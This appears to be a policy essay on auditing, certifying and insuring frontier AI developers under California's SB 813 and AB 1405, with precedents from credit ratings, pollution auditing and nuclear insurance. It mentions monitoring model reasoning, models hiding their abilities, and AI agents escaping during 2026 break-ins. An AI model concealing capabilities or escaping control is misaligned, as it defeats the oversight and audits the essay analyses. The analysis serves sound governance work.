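| | Regulatory markets | SB 813, 2025 drafts | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Government | Private bodies propose plans to the attorney general | The law leaves this open |
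| Must developers use a private body? | Yes | No, but certification helps them in court | No |
| What the private body can do to a developer | Impose rules and penalties | Withdraw certification | Report its findings |
| How the state controls private bodies | It can withdraw their licences | It designates them for three years at a time | It can suspend or end their designation |

The signed law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for an "independent verification organisation". The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, methods and independence, and write procedures for removing an organisation that misstates its findings, has a damaging conflict of interest or lets its cybersecurity lapse. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess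 Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* and says it takes effect in January.

AB 1405 is stricter, but on auditors rather than developers. The final text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This would probably include checking whether a developer follows its safety framework, but might not include testing whether its model can write malicious code, unless the test was part of such a check.

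California has started to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Dropping the legal presumption was sensible, because if a certificate protected companies in court before good standards existed, it would mostly benefit the auditors with the easiest requirements. But without a reward or a requirement, the developers with the most to hide have little reason to take part. A federal law that requires audits, such as the FRONTIER Act, would create demand for the auditors California regulates.

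### Inside an audit

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to check its power-network test. The auditor could learn very little from the final score alone. The developer might have tested a version of the model that refuses to help with hacking, although a determined attacker could get round the refusals. It might have run the test ten times and reported the best result, or changed the model afterwards. To rule these out, the auditor needs a version without the refusals, the records of every run, time with the engineers, and a way to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale.

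*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, calls for auditors to have "deep, secure, and timely access" and divides audits into levels of assurance. Assurance, a term borrowed from accounting, means how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusion. An accountant who briefly reviews a company's books may say only that nothing looked wrong, while a full audit supports a stronger statement. AI audits need the same distinction, because "passed an independent audit" could describe two days of reading documents or several months inside the company.

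AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, but it makes refusals harder to hide because auditors' reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or systems available to them. METR's evaluators have fairly deep access at Anthropic, but by agreement with the company.

The auditor also needs a standard to judge against, ideally one the developer did not write. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only where appropriate ones exist. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but its objection has merit. SB 813 addresses this by requiring the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies. The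 groups could start with the practice targets and passing scores for tests like this one.

Both laws let the company pay its auditor. SB 813 allows payment at market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict of interest.

The auditor then gives its report to the company. AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state, though the auditor has to keep its records for ten years. Under SB 813, designated organisations must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, but these reports cover their methods and funding rather than what they found at particular companies. The public may therefore learn very little about whether the models are safe.

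If the model fails, the auditor has to suggest remedies where appropriate, but AB 1405 doesn't make the company adopt them. A written warning could still count against a company that ignored it and was later sued. That risk gives careful companies a reason to fix the problem, but careless ones may look for an auditor who puts less in writing. A better system would send failed audits to the regulator, who could set a deadline for repairs, order a second audit and, if necessary, restrict the model.

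### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Credit-rating agencies show how private auditing can go wrong when the audited party pays. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and until about 1970 investors paid for the grades. Moody's then began to charge borrowers, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings on average. The gap disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched.

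Official recognition did not solve the problem. From 1975, US regulators tied some financial rules to ratings from credit rating agencies they recognised, which gave borrowers more reason to want a good grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received its top grade that year.

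AI auditors could be even more dependent on their clients, because so few companies train frontier models. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. It has $50 million to lose by annoying the client, and SB 813's ban on result-based fees does not remove that pressure.

AB 1405 restricts some other conflicts of interest. An auditor may not check its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had major responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the developer in the previous twelve months. An individual may not seek a job with the developer while auditing it. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the developer for twelve months after the audit, but the signed text does not. An auditor who hopes to be hired the next month has much the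 same reason to be lenient as one already negotiating for a job.

The most promising remedy is to stop the company from choosing and paying its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of this with several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

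The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and their plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than judgements about a model's future behaviour. But a government could copy most of the scheme by charging large developers a levy, assigning their auditors and having its own testers repeat part of the work. In 2010, Congress asked the US securities regulator to study a similar assignment system for some credit ratings. The regulator never adopted it, which suggests that enacting such a scheme is harder than designing one.

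### Too few people who can do the work

A levy can pay for auditors but can't quickly increase their number. Anthropic's arrangement with METR uses six evaluators. Auditing all six signatories of the White House accord in the same depth would take 36 people, all of whom could probably earn more at a developer. The signatories are due to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, a year before California's deadline for criteria and two years before its registry opens.

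Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because the people who best understand frontier models have often just left a frontier developer. California's twelve-month rule is a reasonable compromise, since it stops people from auditing their own recent work but lets them audit other companies. AB 1405 also requires only that the team as a whole have the necessary skills, so an accounting firm that knows how to examine internal controls could hire a few engineers to examine the tests.

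Engineers on loan from AI companies could also help, as engineers on loan did in the nuclear industry's inspections, provided they don't inspect their own employer. Governments could free up scarce evaluators by reserving the deepest audits for the few developers whose models might cause a catastrophe. A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers does not need an evaluator who can detect when a model is hiding its abilities.

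### How weak is self-regulation without a certifier?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) appears to confirm that companies need an outside checker. It lists twenty ways to control AI models while people are using them, such as identity checks on customers, filters on a model's answers and an emergency off-switch, and rates each one under four arrangements. A "lever" is a central tool of the arrangement, a "supporting" mechanism helps, and a "blocked" one can't work there.

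| Arrangement | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| National regulation | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement between countries | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Self-regulation's only tool is monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers handle this so differently that a single legal rule would fit badly, but they could agree on a common practice.

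The three blocked mechanisms use protected hardware or cryptography to prove things such as which model produced an answer. Somebody has to verify the proof, but Ansari defines self-regulation as having no independent certification body. Ansari acknowledges that the mechanisms are rated as blocked because of this definition. An industry that set up accredited laboratories would not count as self-regulating under it.

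An industry certifier would narrow the gap but not close it. The study's international scenario assumes a shared authority to verify claims, so its ratings give a rough idea of what such a certifier could do. If self-regulation received the same ratings for every mechanism that relies on this kind of proof, one of the three blocked mechanisms would become a lever and the other two would become supporting. Signed records of AI agents' actions and verified test results would also become levers. Self-regulation would then have four levers, still the fewest of any scenario.

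Most of the remaining gap comes from the lack of legal force. Twelve mechanisms count only as supporting because a voluntary agreement can't bind a company that doesn't join it. This is a real weakness of self-regulation, but it is more an assumption of the study than a result. One person assigned all the scenario ratings, and a minor control counts as much as an off-switch. The study also barely covers training and internal testing, when several of the 2026 break-ins happened.

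The top score is more surprising, since cloud platforms are private companies too. They score well because they can cut customers off. Google's cloud platform, for example, keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos, whatever the developer's own policy. So a private body can enforce rules if it controls something the developer needs. But Google also builds models that compete with Anthropic's, and no cloud platform can supervise a model that people run on their own computers.

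### Insurers as inspectors

If the law makes insurance compulsory, AI developers will need cover that insurers control. Insurers also have a reason to care about safety, because they pay when something goes wrong. They can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

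Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that, for frontier AI, insurers' precautions would outweigh this effect under a compulsory scheme that meets several conditions.

- It covers only the leading developers and specified catastrophes, so that the insurer concentrates on a few large risks.
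- It requires cover of about $2 billion or more, with no exceptions for biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Faced with a limit of $100 million, an insurer might simply wait and see what claims came in.
- The insurer must be financially strong and can't be a pure captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive would have little reason to challenge the developer.
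- The law makes clear who is liable, preferably without the victim having to prove carelessness. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help its customers avoid blame than avoid accidents.

The last condition addresses a serious complaint about cyber insurance. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that lawyers hired by insurers buried damaging information. A single insurer might also want low safety standards across the industry, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its peers.

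Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Its members would share the savings from preventing accidents and could lend it engineers. If developers refused, the government could force ordinary insurers to cover them jointly. American nuclear insurance offers some support for using a specialised insurer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its prices partly on what it finds.

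Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might benefit from compulsory insurance, although it did not fund the paper. The paper acknowledges that nearly all the relevant experts work for the developers, so an insurer may struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones. It would then base its prices on crude measures such as a company's size. That might discourage developers from releasing models too widely, but it wouldn't reward them for better safeguards.

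Trout replies that insurers can also make particular precautions a condition of cover. They have coped quite well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with dangers they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The break-ins of 2026 should help insurers, because they can no longer overlook the possibility that an AI agent will escape.

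### Losses too large to insure

The available insurance would cover only a tiny share of the losses from an AI catastrophe. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, whereas insurance against cyberattacks typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. The market for cover much above $500 million would probably fail unless the government intervened.

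In the hypothetical race, even $2 billion of insurance cover would do little to encourage proper care. That care cost $2 billion and cut the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points. It would save an insurer liable for at most $2 billion only $30 million on average, so the insurer couldn't afford a premium discount anywhere near large enough.

Insurers could still pay for cheaper precautions. For an insurer with $2 billion at stake, a $10 million improvement to a test environment that cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% would save $20 million on average. The insurer could also refuse cover until the developer made a more expensive change. But because it would bear only $2 billion of a $1 trillion disaster, it would have no financial reason to insist on every precaution that society needs.

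Nuclear liability insurance in the United States has two layers. Each plant carries about $500 million of private coverage. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, which gives each operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. Frontier AI developers could have a similar arrangement, although the law would have to make clear that they could press one another on safety without breaking antitrust rules.

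Trout also discusses a government backstop for losses beyond the private limit. The government would need to charge for it according to risk, because free protection would encourage recklessness. It would also need its own experts to set the price, and Trout accepts that relying on private regulation could stop it from developing that expertise.

If six developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion, together they would cover at most 6% of a $1 trillion loss. No realistic charge on them would cover the rest, and money could not undo the deaths. A public authority therefore has to be able to stop a model before it causes damage on that scale, even if the developer has passed its audit and paid its premium.
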